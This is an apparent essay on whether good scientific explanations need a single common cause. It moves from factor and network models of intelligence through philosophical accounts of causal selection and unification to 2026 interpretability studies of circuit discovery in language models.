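The network theory and the common-cause theory can also fit the same data equally well. Let xᵢ be 1 if a patient has symptom i and 0 if not. In a simple network where the link between symptoms i and j has strength aᵢaⱼ, the probability of any pattern of symptoms is proportional to

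exp(Σ bᵢxᵢ + ½(Σ aᵢxᵢ)²)

The number bᵢ reflects how readily a symptom appears by itself, and multiplying out the square produces a term for each pair of linked symptoms. For any number s, exp(s²/2) is the average of exp(sθ) when θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If we put Σaᵢxᵢ in place of s, the expression becomes an average over θ of

exp(x₁(b₁ + a₁θ)) × exp(x₂(b₂ + a₂θ)) × …

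This expression has a separate factor for each symptom, so the symptoms are independent once we fix θ. We would expect the same if θ were a hidden common cause, such as the severity of an underlying disease. The formula no longer contains the direct links, but it gives every pattern of symptoms the same probability as before.

Other networks may need several hidden variables. Joost Kruis and Gunter Maris's *Three representations of the Ising model* (2016) shows that the same data have a third interpretation, in which the observed variables jointly produce a common effect.

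Correlations can still rule out particular models. If r₁₂r₃₄ and r₁₃r₂₄ differ by more than chance allows, a single general factor cannot be the whole explanation. But a supporter of g can add factors that affect only some of the tests, and a follower of Thomson can assume that related tests share more bonds than they would by chance. So we cannot, in general, use correlations to tell whether there is one cause or many.

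### What interventions can settle

Defenders of a common cause can reply that models with the same correlations may predict different effects from an intervention. Van der Maas and colleagues accept this, and say that experiments would be the ideal way to show that one ability helps another. They illustrate the difference with thermometers and an economic index. Temperature causes the thermometer readings, but the index only summarises how companies are doing. Heating the room raises every thermometer's reading, but holding a match to one thermometer leaves the others unchanged.

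The three models of intelligence can be compared in the same way. Suppose four tests have correlations of 0.27 with each other, and training raises the score on one of them by one standard deviation.

| Model | What the training changes | Gain on each other test |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | Only what is specific to the trained test | 0 |
| One factor | g itself | 1 |
| Thomson | All the bonds the trained test uses, equally | 0.27 |
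| Mutualism | The trained ability, with time for the others to respond | 0.125 |

The predictions clearly differ, but they depend on what the training changes, which is hard to find out. Someone who has learned a trick for one test may score higher on it without any change in g, the bonds or the ability itself.

Many researchers have tried to raise intelligence by training working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled the results of 87 publications on such training. People improved on other tests of working memory, but showed no convincing gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic compared with control groups that received some other training. This counts against the idea that working memory is the common cause behind g, unless the training improved only performance on memory tests. It also counts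 against Thomson's model, if the training strengthened all the bonds that those tests use.

The result is less of a problem for mutualism. In the four-ability example, a gain of 0.4 standard deviations in working memory would raise the other abilities by only 0.05, an effect too small for most training studies to detect. Van der Maas and colleagues note that learning in one area often has little effect on others, and that their model needs only weak, sparse links. This makes the model compatible with the evidence but hard to refute.

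Other interventions have had wider effects. In a 2006 trial, Michael Zimmermann and colleagues gave iodine or a placebo to 310 iodine-deficient Albanian schoolchildren, and the iodine improved results on four of seven tests. Iodine deficiency is therefore a shared cause of poor performance on several tests in that population. But the body needs iodine to make thyroid hormone, which affects the whole brain, so iodine might act on thousands of separate bonds at once, and the trial doesn't prove that g is a single thing.

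For mental disorders, the most useful experiments treat one symptom and measure the others. In *The effects of improving sleep on mental health*, Daniel Freeman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 3,755 students with insomnia to either an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy for sleep or usual care. Students offered the course slept better and also reported slightly less paranoia and slightly fewer hallucinations. This is what we would expect if poor sleep helps cause the other symptoms. If the symptoms had only a common cause and did not affect one another, the course could have reduced paranoia only by acting on that cause. This remains possible, because a therapy that changes how people think about sleep may also change how they think about other things.

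## Whether the causes in a good explanation must belong together

A trial like Freeman's can show that poor sleep is one cause of paranoia. It does not settle which of the many causes of a patient's paranoia an explanation should mention, or whether those causes need to have anything in common. Philosophers call the first question the problem of causal selection, and discuss the second mostly in debates about unification.

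### Every condition, or one cause?

Mill writes in *A System of Logic* that "the cause of a phenomenon is the assemblage of its conditions". When a man eats a certain dish and dies, people say the dish killed him, but he might have lived if he had had a stronger constitution. Mill counted the man's constitution as part of the cause as much as the dish, and thought it capricious to single out either. Many philosophers of causation still agree. In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee describe an "egalitarian" concept of causation, on which everything an effect depends on is equally a cause. On this concept, the electricity reaching a laptop causes an email to be sent just as the click on "send" does.

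The choice looks less arbitrary once we know which comparison the speaker has in mind, as with Mackie's question about influenza. Germund Hesslow applied this idea to causal selection in the 1980s. Fruit flies with a mutation called vestigial have stumps for wings if they grow up at 25 °C, but much longer wings if they grow up above about 30 °C. The mutation explains why a fly has stumps when ordinary flies in the same jar don't, while the cooler temperature explains why it has stumps when mutants from a hotter jar don't. Rebecca Schweder adds that the comparison depends on the beliefs of both the person asking and the person answering.

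Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, tries to make the choice of causes depend less on the speaker. He distinguishes potential difference makers, which would change the effect if they varied, from actual ones, which do vary in a real population and account for the variation in the effect. A bacterium needs the enzyme RNA polymerase to copy its DNA into many different RNA molecules. But the same type of enzyme makes all these molecules, so differences in the DNA, not the enzyme, explain why their sequences differ. In animals and plants, the cell also cuts and rejoins the RNA in various ways, so DNA is not the only actual difference maker.

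Waters meant this to answer the causal parity thesis, which holds that genes have no special standing among the causes of an organism's traits. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepts that biologists may have good reason to concentrate on genes but denies that Waters's distinction defeats the thesis. Someone still has to choose the population to which the distinction is applied. If a gardener plants cuttings from one rose in different soils, the soil is the actual difference maker and the genes explain none of the variation.

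### What makes one cause better than another

*Causal selection in context* (2025) surveys accounts of which features the causes in exemplary scientific explanations share. The three features that James Woodward made prominent are stability, specificity and proportionality.

A causal relationship is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. A bullet through the heart kills in almost any surroundings. Woodward contrasts this with a case from David Lewis, who imagined writing a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. Other candidates then take other jobs, meet other people and have children who would not otherwise have existed. Those children's existence depends on the letter, but it would not have done so if almost any small detail along the way had been different.

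A cause is specific if it has many settings that produce many different effects. A radio's tuning dial is specific in this sense, but its on/off switch is not. DNA is more like the dial, and RNA polymerase is more like the switch.

Proportionality concerns how specifically a cause is described. Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, which pecks at a scarlet triangle. The right explanation is that the triangle was red. "Because it was scarlet" is too narrow, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, and "because it was coloured" is too broad. Aristotle likewise objected to explaining the angle sum of an isosceles triangle by its equal sides.

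Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that these standards can't do this job without some limit on which variables an explanation may use. Suppose our variable for the triangle's colour has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and ignores cyan, so it pecks exactly when the variable's value is "scarlet", and proportionality gives no reason to prefer "red". Requiring the values to cover every possibility creates another problem, because the pigeon also pecks when someone scatters grain, and would peck if a scientist stimulated the right part of its brain. The variable that best matches the pecking then has one value for "red, or grain, or stimulation, or anything else that makes it peck" and another for everything that doesn't. The explanation becomes that the pigeon pecked because something was present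 that makes it peck, which is nearly vacuous.

This is a serious objection, because the vacuous explanation also does well on stability. Franklin-Hall's *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* proposes a trade-off between stability and abstraction, in which an explanation should leave out as much as it can without becoming fragile. On this account, we can leave oxygen out of the explanation of a match-lit fire because doing so makes the explanation only slightly less stable.

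Some of our preferences among explanations may have more to do with conversation than with causes. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start from how speakers answer "what if things had been different?" They show that an account of cooperative conversation yields both familiar explanatory virtues and the influence of norms, such as our readiness to blame the person who broke a rule. Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, warns against inferring too much from the influence of norms, because selecting a cause is only one kind of causal judgment. Even if people's values affect which cause they name, it doesn't follow that those values affect what causes what.

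None of these standards requires the causes in an explanation to be related to one another. We can score the match and the oxygen separately for stability and specificity, and their scores would stay the same if fire also needed a third, unrelated cause. Someone who thinks good explanations need a core therefore needs a different argument for that view.

### Many facts from few patterns

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argues that explanations unify phenomena, leaving us fewer facts to accept without explanation. Explaining the behaviour of water by the behaviour of its molecules does more than replace one puzzling fact with another, because the new fact also accounts for a great deal else. The molecular theory of gases, for example, accounts for both the relation between pressure and volume and the rates at which gases diffuse.

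Facts are hard to count because unrelated laws can be joined into one sentence. Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, both follow from the single sentence that joins them with "and". Hempel and Oppenheim noticed in 1948 that this derivation explains nothing, but they could not say in general what was wrong with it. Friedman tries to exclude it by counting only claims that we could have grounds to accept independently. Astronomers can have good evidence for Kepler's laws without any for Boyle's, so the combined sentence counts as two claims, and deriving the two laws from it does not reduce the number of claims we have to accept.

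Philip Kitcher replied in 1976 that Friedman's formal account of explanation excludes too much. When a gas expands without gaining or losing heat, we can derive how its pressure falls from the gas law and the conservation of energy together. Neither law is enough alone, and we can accept either without the other, so the pair has trouble counting as an explanation on Friedman's account. Gemes (1994), in *Explanation, Unification, & Content*, repairs the account by redefining what a sentence's content includes. Whether or not the repair works, the example shows that two independent laws, joined only by "and", can explain how a gas behaves.

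Kitcher's own theory, which he set out most fully in 1989, counts patterns of argument instead of laws. A pattern is an argument with blanks, plus rules for filling them. One of his patterns explains why two groups of organisms, G and G′, share a trait F:

1. G and G′ descend from a common ancestral group.
2. Nearly all members of that group had F.
3. F is heritable.
4. Nothing changed F along either line of descent.

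Therefore nearly all members of G and G′ have F.

Biologists can use this argument pattern to explain the single hooves of horses and zebras or the blowholes of dolphins and sperm whales. According to Kitcher, scientists explain best when they derive the most conclusions from the fewest and most stringent patterns. Jeffrey Roland explains that a pattern's stringency comes from the argument's form and from the limits on what may fill its blanks. In this pattern, only a trait can replace F, and only groups of organisms can replace G and G′.

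Kitcher uses stringency to guard against false unity. The single pattern "P and Q, therefore P" would let us derive every fact, but it scores very badly for stringency because any sentences can fill its blanks. In less extreme cases, we have to weigh a gain in stringency against a larger number of patterns, and it is unclear how much weight each should get.

Hitchcock and Woodward object that unification is the wrong measure of depth. On their account, one explanation is deeper than another if its generalisation holds under a wider range of changes, so that we can use it to work out more about what would have happened if things had been different.

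Even if Kitcher is right that good explanations share their patterns, it doesn't follow that the things they explain share a cause. Horses and zebras inherited their hooves from one common ancestor, and dolphins and sperm whales inherited their blowholes from another. Both explanations appeal to common ancestry, but the ancestors are separate causes.

### "This or that" as an explanation

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens requires an explanation to be unified in a stricter sense. He starts from a detailed and true causal model of how an event came about, and removes whatever makes no difference to whether it happened. He calls the result an explanatory kernel. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the kernel has to balance generality, cohesion and accuracy.

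Mackie's house fire shows what cohesion is for. A full model gives the exact temperature of the short-circuit. The house would have burned if the wire had been a little cooler, so we replace the exact figure with a range. We could make the model more general still:

(short-circuit and its conditions) or (overturned oil stove and its conditions)

Suppose a short-circuit burned down a house, and someone explains the fire by saying that there was "a short-circuit or an oil stove". This statement is true, because there was a short-circuit, and it guarantees the fire. It also fits more possible fires than the short-circuit alone, so we should prefer it if generality were all we wanted. But anyone who asked why the house burned down would still ask which of the two caused it.

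Strevens rules out a model that could be made true by either a faulty wire or an overturned stove. He requires the different ways in which a model could be true to be causally contiguous, meaning that we can get from any one to any other through small changes in how the effect comes about, with the model remaining true at each step. We can get from a hotter wire to a cooler one a degree at a time, but no such series within the model leads from a faulty wire to an overturned stove.

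Causes of different kinds can form a fully cohesive explanation if they act together. A model of a fire lit by a match needs both the match and oxygen, and every way of making the model true includes both, so it does not matter that they are unrelated. The cohesion requirement rules out joining alternative causes with "or" and treating them as one. Boyd's property clusters may violate this requirement, since different processes could hold the same cluster together in different cases.

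Hall, in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, picks out cohesion as one of two concepts central to Strevens's project that need closer examination. One reason to examine it is that describing the causes slightly differently can restore cohesion. "Something hot touched something inflammable" covers the wire, the stove and every case in between, so it is cohesive. Aristotle broadened his description in the same way when he widened the subject from vines to broad-leaved plants. The broader description of the fire explains why it happened, but it wouldn't help the owner decide whether to rewire the house or buy a safer stove.

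The ban also applies only when we are explaining a single event. If a fire officer asks why forty houses in a town burned down last winter, "some had faulty wiring and others had oil stoves" is a good answer, because each caused some of the fires.

### Jade

The same problem arises for kinds. Of the two minerals that share the name "jade", jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, asks whether "Jade is green" could be a law. (Real jade also comes in white and other colours, but he needs only a simple example.)

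Jade is either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite. Suppose that every piece of jade anyone has examined was green, and we then discover from the records that every piece was jadeite. Kim argues that we should no longer consider it well confirmed that all jade is green, because we have excellent evidence that jadeite is green and none that nephrite is. The law about jade was really two laws, one for each mineral, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Kim takes this as a sign that jade is not the sort of kind that laws are about.

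Suppose that before looking at any samples, we give the laws "all jadeite is green" and "all nephrite is green" a probability of 0.5 each and treat them as independent. The probability that all jade is green is then 0.25. A million green pieces of jadeite raise the first law's probability almost to 1, so the probability that all jade is green rises to almost 0.5. In a sense the evidence has confirmed the generalisation, by nearly ruling out one way for it to be false. But the probability that the next piece of nephrite will be green hasn't changed.

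Kim adds that if we ignored this, we could confirm any claim using unrelated evidence. For example, observing green emeralds would support "everything that is an emerald or a raven is green", which implies that ravens are green.

An opponent might say that we can split any kind like this. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet nobody thinks "all emeralds are green" is two laws. Kim replies that an "or" in the description is a problem only when the things it joins are too unlike for us to expect the same behaviour from both. We expect emeralds to behave alike wherever they come from, so the "or" is harmless in their case.

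Fodor's main concern is psychology. Hilary Putnam had argued in 1967 that pain can't be a single type of brain state, because octopuses feel pain and have very different brains from ours. Philosophers say that pain is multiply realised, meaning that it can be a different physical state in different creatures. Fodor concluded in 1974 that psychology can't be reduced to physics. A reduction would have to match pain with a single physical kind, but the only match is a wild disjunction such as "human state, or reptile state, or Martian state". Yet he also held that pain is a genuine kind with its own laws.

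Kim replies to Fodor that if pain occurs exactly when the disjunction does, pain should be just as unfit for laws. Suppose sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious because of how human brains work. A Martian's brain works differently, so the human evidence gives us no reason to expect such pains to make Martians anxious. Psychology then divides into a theory of human pain, a theory of reptile pain and so on. It may divide further, since Kim allows that the neural basis of pain could change over time even within one organism.

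McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, traces the argument to Kim's assumption that no causal powers emerge by magic at the higher level, and rejects the conclusion. Fodor, replying in *Special sciences* (1997), accepts that jade is a disjunction but denies that pain is like jade. Only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, so being jade is just being one or the other. But a creature with a quite new physical make-up could feel pain, so being in pain is something other than having one of a list of physical states. Fodor leaves it to scientists to discover whether laws about pain hold across different creatures. He thinks the success of sciences like psychology shows that very different mechanisms often produce the same regularities, but admits he doesn't know why. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there anything except physics?*, complains that Fodor wavers over whether the independence of these sciences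 concerns what we can know or how the world is.

Kim seems right that evidence about one mechanism does not extend to another just because the two share a name and a role. But there can be other reasons to expect different mechanisms to behave similarly. Older thermostats contain a metal strip that bends as it cools, and newer ones have an electronic sensor. Someone who had tested only the old type could still expect the new ones to turn on the heating in a cold room, because manufacturers discard designs that don't. She could not expect them to break down in the same way, since the metal strip doesn't need a battery and so can't fail when one runs flat. If natural selection has favoured anxiety after injury in many species, laws about pain could hold across different brains for the same reason, and would fail where selection has had no influence.

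Even jade is more unified for some purposes than for others. Jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, are both unusually hard to break because their crystals interlock. A carver who knew this about jadeite and saw the same texture in nephrite would have good reason to expect nephrite to be tough too, but not to predict its density or chemical composition from jadeite's.

### Do explanations of the parts explain the whole?

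Lists of separate explanations raise one more problem, which is easiest to see in mathematics, where no missing evidence can confuse the issue. Consider two equations in whole numbers:

2x²(x² − 1) = 3(y² − 1)

x(x − 1)/2 = 2ⁿ − 1

Two equations have the same five positive whole-number solutions for x: 1, 2, 3, 6 and 91. Mathematicians can prove which values solve each equation, and the two proofs together establish that the solutions match. Lange's *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* uses examples like this to argue that such a match is a coincidence if no single proof explains both results.

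His contrasting case comes from the keypad of a calculator. Take any row, column or diagonal of the digits 1 to 9, type it forwards and then backwards, and the result is divisible by 37. For example, 123321 = 37 × 3,333. There are sixteen such numbers, and we could check them one at a time. That would prove the claim and still make it look like a fluke. But each line consists of three evenly spaced digits, a, a + d and a + 2d, so the number is always

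111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221(91a + 10d)

and 1,221 is 3 × 11 × 37. One proof covers all sixteen, so the pattern is no coincidence. The geometer who proved her theorem separately for each type of triangle was in the position of someone who had checked the sixteen numbers.

Lange thinks this matters in science too, because two laws about physically different processes can resemble each other for a mathematical reason. A weight on an ideal spring and the charge in a simple electrical circuit both obey an equation of the form x″ = −ω²x, so the time for one oscillation doesn't depend on its size. The two would probably fail Strevens's test of cohesion, because they have no common cause and no series of small physical steps connects them, but they still have a common explanation. This is awkward for Strevens, whose account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches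 to Scientific Explanation*, treats all explanations as causal in at least an extended sense.

A character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) argues that explaining each part separately explains the whole. Once someone has given the cause of each of twenty particles, he says, it would be unreasonable to ask for the cause of all twenty. An example from mechanics in Mill's chapter *Of the Composition of Causes* supports this for some wholes. When one force drives a body north and another drives it east, each force has its full effect, and the body ends up exactly where it would have gone if they had acted one after the other. Explaining the two movements therefore fully explains the body's position.

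David Owens argues in *Causes and Coincidences* (1992) that when independent processes produce the parts of a coincidence, the parts have causes but their occurring together has none. Suppose two old friends run into each other at a railway station, where one has come for the dentist next door and the other is on her way to visit her mother. We can trace each journey in full detail and still not find a reason why they met.

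The two answers fit different questions. If "the whole" is only the fact that one friend was there and so was the other, Hume's character is right, and the two journeys explain it. If we want to know why they were at the *same* station, we are asking how the journeys are related, and if the journeys had separate histories, we can answer only that there was no common reason. That answer can be correct, and we shouldn't insist on a hidden cause whenever two things match.

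Suppose instead that both friends were on their way to the same party. Each still bought her own ticket and made her own way to the platform, so a list of what happened to each might look much the same as before. The two cases differ in what happens when we change a cause. If the host moves the party to another town, both friends will turn up at the station there, whereas in the earlier case moving the dentist would redirect only one of them.

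## When two circuits count as two mechanisms

Moving the party would show whether the two friends at the station had a common reason to be there, and researchers can make similar changes inside a neural network. They usually begin by looking for a circuit, the subset of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour. Two studies from 2026 show that researchers can't safely infer the number of mechanisms behind a behaviour from the number of circuits they find, whether they find one or two that look different.

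### How researchers find a circuit

A language model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual way to find a circuit for such a task. It treats the network as a graph, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and the connections carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections. The search has four steps:

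1. Collect prompts that represent the task, and pair each with an altered prompt that lacks the crucial clue. In the example, an unrelated name replaces the second "John".
2. For each prompt, score every connection by how much the output changes when that connection carries its activity from the altered prompt instead.
3. Average each connection's scores over all the prompts.
4. Keep the connections with the highest averages, stopping when they reproduce enough of the behaviour, usually at least 80 per cent.

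Testing connections one at a time is slow, and larger models have about a million of them. So most methods estimate the scores from gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes.

The measure of success is the circuit's faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here G is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, ∅ is the network with every component ablated, and m measures how much more strongly the network favours the right answer than a wrong one, such as "Mary" over "John". If m is 4 for the full network, −1 for the fully ablated one and 3 for the circuit, then the faithfulness f is 4/5, or 0.8. Faithfulness exceeds 1 if the circuit does better than the full network, and is negative if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated one.

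The averaging step takes for granted that all the prompts use the same mechanism. Suppose a share p of the prompts are of type A and the rest are of type B. The average score of a connection e is

s(e) = p s_A(e) + (1 − p) s_B(e)

Now suppose the two types of prompt rely on entirely different connections. In an even mixture, a connection that scores 0.8 on type A and 0 on type B averages 0.4, and so does one with the opposite scores. If useless connections average 0.05, the search will include both useful ones in the circuit. The search can only return one circuit, whatever the network is doing, so here it returns one that contains two mechanisms. This circuit can be faithful on every prompt because it contains the connections each type relies on, provided the surplus ones do no harm. In Mackie's notation, with letters now standing for parts of the network, the behaviour has the form "AB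 or CD", and the circuit contains all four parts.

### A faithful circuit with two mechanisms inside

Rai and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models, using GPT-2 Small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The four tasks were indirect object identification, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeating list of names) and entity binding (naming the object in a given box after reading which object is in which box). For each model, they left out the tasks it did badly, so they tested only Llama on all four.

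They found a circuit for each task, tested it on the other tasks, and then ran the search again on an even mixture of two tasks. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Even mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. Someone who saw only the bottom row might think that Llama uses the same mechanism to add numbers and track boxes.

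The contents of the mixed circuit suggest otherwise. It shared 15 per cent of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55 per cent with only the entity-binding circuit, 28 per cent with both and 2 per cent with neither. Across all the mixtures, 88 to 99 per cent of the connections were in at least one of the single-task circuits. The search had mostly combined two circuits rather than found a new one that did both tasks. The connections common to both could be a core, but they could also be a background condition, like the oxygen in Mackie's house fires, needed for almost anything the model does with text.

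Pooling does not always happen. When the researchers used a cruder estimate of the scores, the pattern held for seven of nine pairs of tasks. With that method, the circuit for the mixture of addition and entity binding in Llama had a faithfulness of 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had in effect picked one task. Rai and colleagues claim only that a search can merge two mechanisms and that the faithfulness score will not reveal it, but this is enough to undermine the inference from one faithful circuit to one mechanism.

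### Variants of a single task

Addition and entity binding are so different that few researchers would mix them by accident. It is more worrying that prompts for a single task might use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of name, but not the task itself. For example, they replaced "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y", or asked about the last of eight boxes instead of the first.

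They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tried it on 200 test prompts from another variant. The measure of failure compares the borrowed circuit with the one found on the target variant itself:

shortfall from i to j = f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ)

Here Cᵢ is the circuit found on variant i, and Dⱼ is the test set for variant j. To allow for chance, they repeatedly resampled the test prompts and measured how much a circuit's score on its own variant changed. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded this variation. They compared 136 pairs of variants across the three models.

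| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Sequence completion transferred every time.

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed both ways as their best evidence for different mechanisms within a task. Three of these pairs involve the change from names to letters, which failed in all three models. A fourth compares prompts about three people with prompts that contain a distracting extra sentence. The other three compare questions about the last of eight boxes with questions about an earlier box.

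These failures differ greatly in size. In Qwen, the circuit for the third box has a faithfulness of 0.39 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit. But the circuit for the last box has a faithfulness of 0.92 on questions about the fourth, compared with 0.98 for the fourth box's own circuit. That shortfall only just exceeds the noise floor, and a circuit that recovers 92 per cent of the behaviour has largely captured the mechanism. The failures between addition and entity binding were much larger.

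The noise floor also leaves out chance variation in the circuit search. The researchers resampled the test prompts but kept the circuit fixed, so the floor does not reflect how much a circuit would change if they searched again with new prompts. When they split the prompts for one variant in half and searched each half, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. (Two random circuits of the same size would overlap by about 0.03.) Much of the difference between any two circuits may therefore come from the search.

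### What one-way transfer shows

Transfer in only one direction was the most common result, and it is the hardest to interpret. In Qwen, the circuit for the last box has a faithfulness of 1.22 on questions about the first box, higher than the 0.80 of the first box's own circuit. But the first box's circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit.

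According to Rai and colleagues, either one mechanism includes the other or the two are distinct but partly overlap. If one includes the other, the model might need only A to answer questions about the first box and both A and X for the last box, which would be a core plus a specific cause. But the last box's circuit could also contain the first box's mechanism alongside a separate one of its own, perhaps because the model runs both on every prompt and relies on only one. Transfer cannot distinguish these cases, since it shows only that a circuit contains enough to handle the new prompts. Ablating A would help, because the model should then also fail on questions about the last box if A is a core, but still answer them if A merely runs alongside a separate mechanism for those questions.

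Sometimes a circuit fails to transfer because it is poor. In GPT-2, a circuit found on prompts that mention the recipient before the giver ("When Mary and John…, John gave") has a faithfulness of 0.59 on those prompts and 0.52 on giver-first prompts. The circuit found on giver-first prompts has a faithfulness of 0.85 on those and 0.55 on recipient-first prompts. This counts as one-way transfer, because the giver-first circuit nearly matches the recipient-first circuit on recipient-first prompts, but the recipient-first circuit falls far short on giver-first prompts. That failure is weak evidence of a second mechanism, because the recipient-first circuit does almost as badly on the prompts it came from, where it captures little more than half of the behaviour.

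Rai and colleagues also warn that if a model is much less accurate on one variant, a drop may reflect that variant's difficulty rather than a different mechanism. It would be a mistake to add the 86 one-way pairs to the 7 and conclude that two-thirds of the comparisons revealed separate mechanisms.

### Different circuits that do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were, to test whether differences between circuits reflected different mechanisms.

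The researchers tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model read five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, and had to produce the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a control group that mixed the bands. The researchers used three independent samples of prompts for each model in each of the five conditions, and obtained 75 circuits.

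They used a search method called ACDC, which starts from the whole network and removes connections one by one if doing so hardly changes the output. The circuits it found looked specialised. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 0.37. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more, and in every model this gap was too consistent to be chance. Circuits for rarer words were larger in all but the smallest model.

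To test what the differences did, Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the connections that appeared in all five conditions, added those that appeared in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. Connections that did something special for rare words should have helped with rare words much more than with common ones. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, which is 97 per cent as much. The figure was 81 per cent in the smallest model, which could barely do the task, and at least 92 per cent in the rest. The researchers call this pattern "phantom specialization".

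The 75 circuits have a core only if we define it loosely. The connections present in all five conditions recover 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14 per cent in the largest. Connections present in at least three of the five recover at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. This resembles the kind defined by any two of three processes, which had no process common to every case. Here, though, the varying connections seem to be different ways to do the same job. Many of the shared connections involve two types of attention head known for copying. One type records which word came before each word, and the other finds the earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it.

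Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy. Suppose a signal can take either of two routes, and each is enough. A search that removes connections one at a time can remove the first route without loss, but must then keep the second. A slight change in the prompts may make the search remove the second route first and keep the other. The resulting circuits look different, although the network has both routes and has done the same thing throughout.

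Some redundant components become active only after damage. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023) on the "Hydra effect", in which backup attention heads contribute more when researchers ablate important ones. Researchers have also seen such backups in the circuit for indirect object identification. Ablation can therefore make an important component look unimportant.

The same study helps resolve the doubt about Rai and colleagues' noise floor. In the largest Pythia model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections recurred in all three searches on the same band. Even so, the circuits' accuracy on prompts from another sample of that band was 99 to 102 per cent of their accuracy on their own sample. If this holds more widely, chance differences between searches seldom cause transfers to fail, and the larger failures in Rai and colleagues' study are probably real.

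It also offers circuit size as another explanation of one-way transfer. In the largest model, circuits for rare words scored 92 per cent on common words, while circuits for common words scored 72 per cent on rare words. This was probably because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. When the researchers repeated the experiment with subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are"), circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Rai and colleagues compared circuits with equal shares of the network's connections, so size can't explain their asymmetries in the same way.

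### Could the tests have found two mechanisms?

A finding of no difference means little if the tests could not have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a case they knew had two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task where the prompt's first symbol determined the rule. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and copy what followed it; under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

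Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Without searching for circuits, the researchers then checked that the rules used different parts of the network. In six models, ablating the attention heads in the upper three layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the opposite.

In all six, the procedure that had found no specialisation by word frequency found clear specialisation by rule. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Transfer was about −6 per cent, compared with 81 to 97 per cent for word frequency.

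The researchers also checked the copying result by activation patching, which does not depend on which connections ACDC selected. They moved the residual stream at the final position from a run on one band's words into a run on another's, and checked whether the model then gave the first run's answer. Every model except the smallest did so at least 94 per cent of the time, and patching between bands worked as well as patching within one.

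This negative result has limits, most of which Bayat Makou and colleagues state. Connections found in one band helped their own band slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. This advantage vanished when the researchers set ablated activity to zero, but in the three largest models that also pushed accuracy close to chance, leaving little room for a difference to appear. ACDC also keeps or removes a connection for the whole text at once, so the transfer test would not detect rare and common words using the same connection at different positions. The positive control used tiny models with two rules that the researchers designed to be separate, so it doesn't show that the procedure would detect two mechanisms competing in a model trained on ordinary text.

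### Why overlap misleads

Counting circuits does not prove how many mechanisms there are, even if the circuits are faithful. The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Making words rarer seems to leave the copying mechanism unchanged, whereas asking about the last box instead of the third may change how the model finds the answer.

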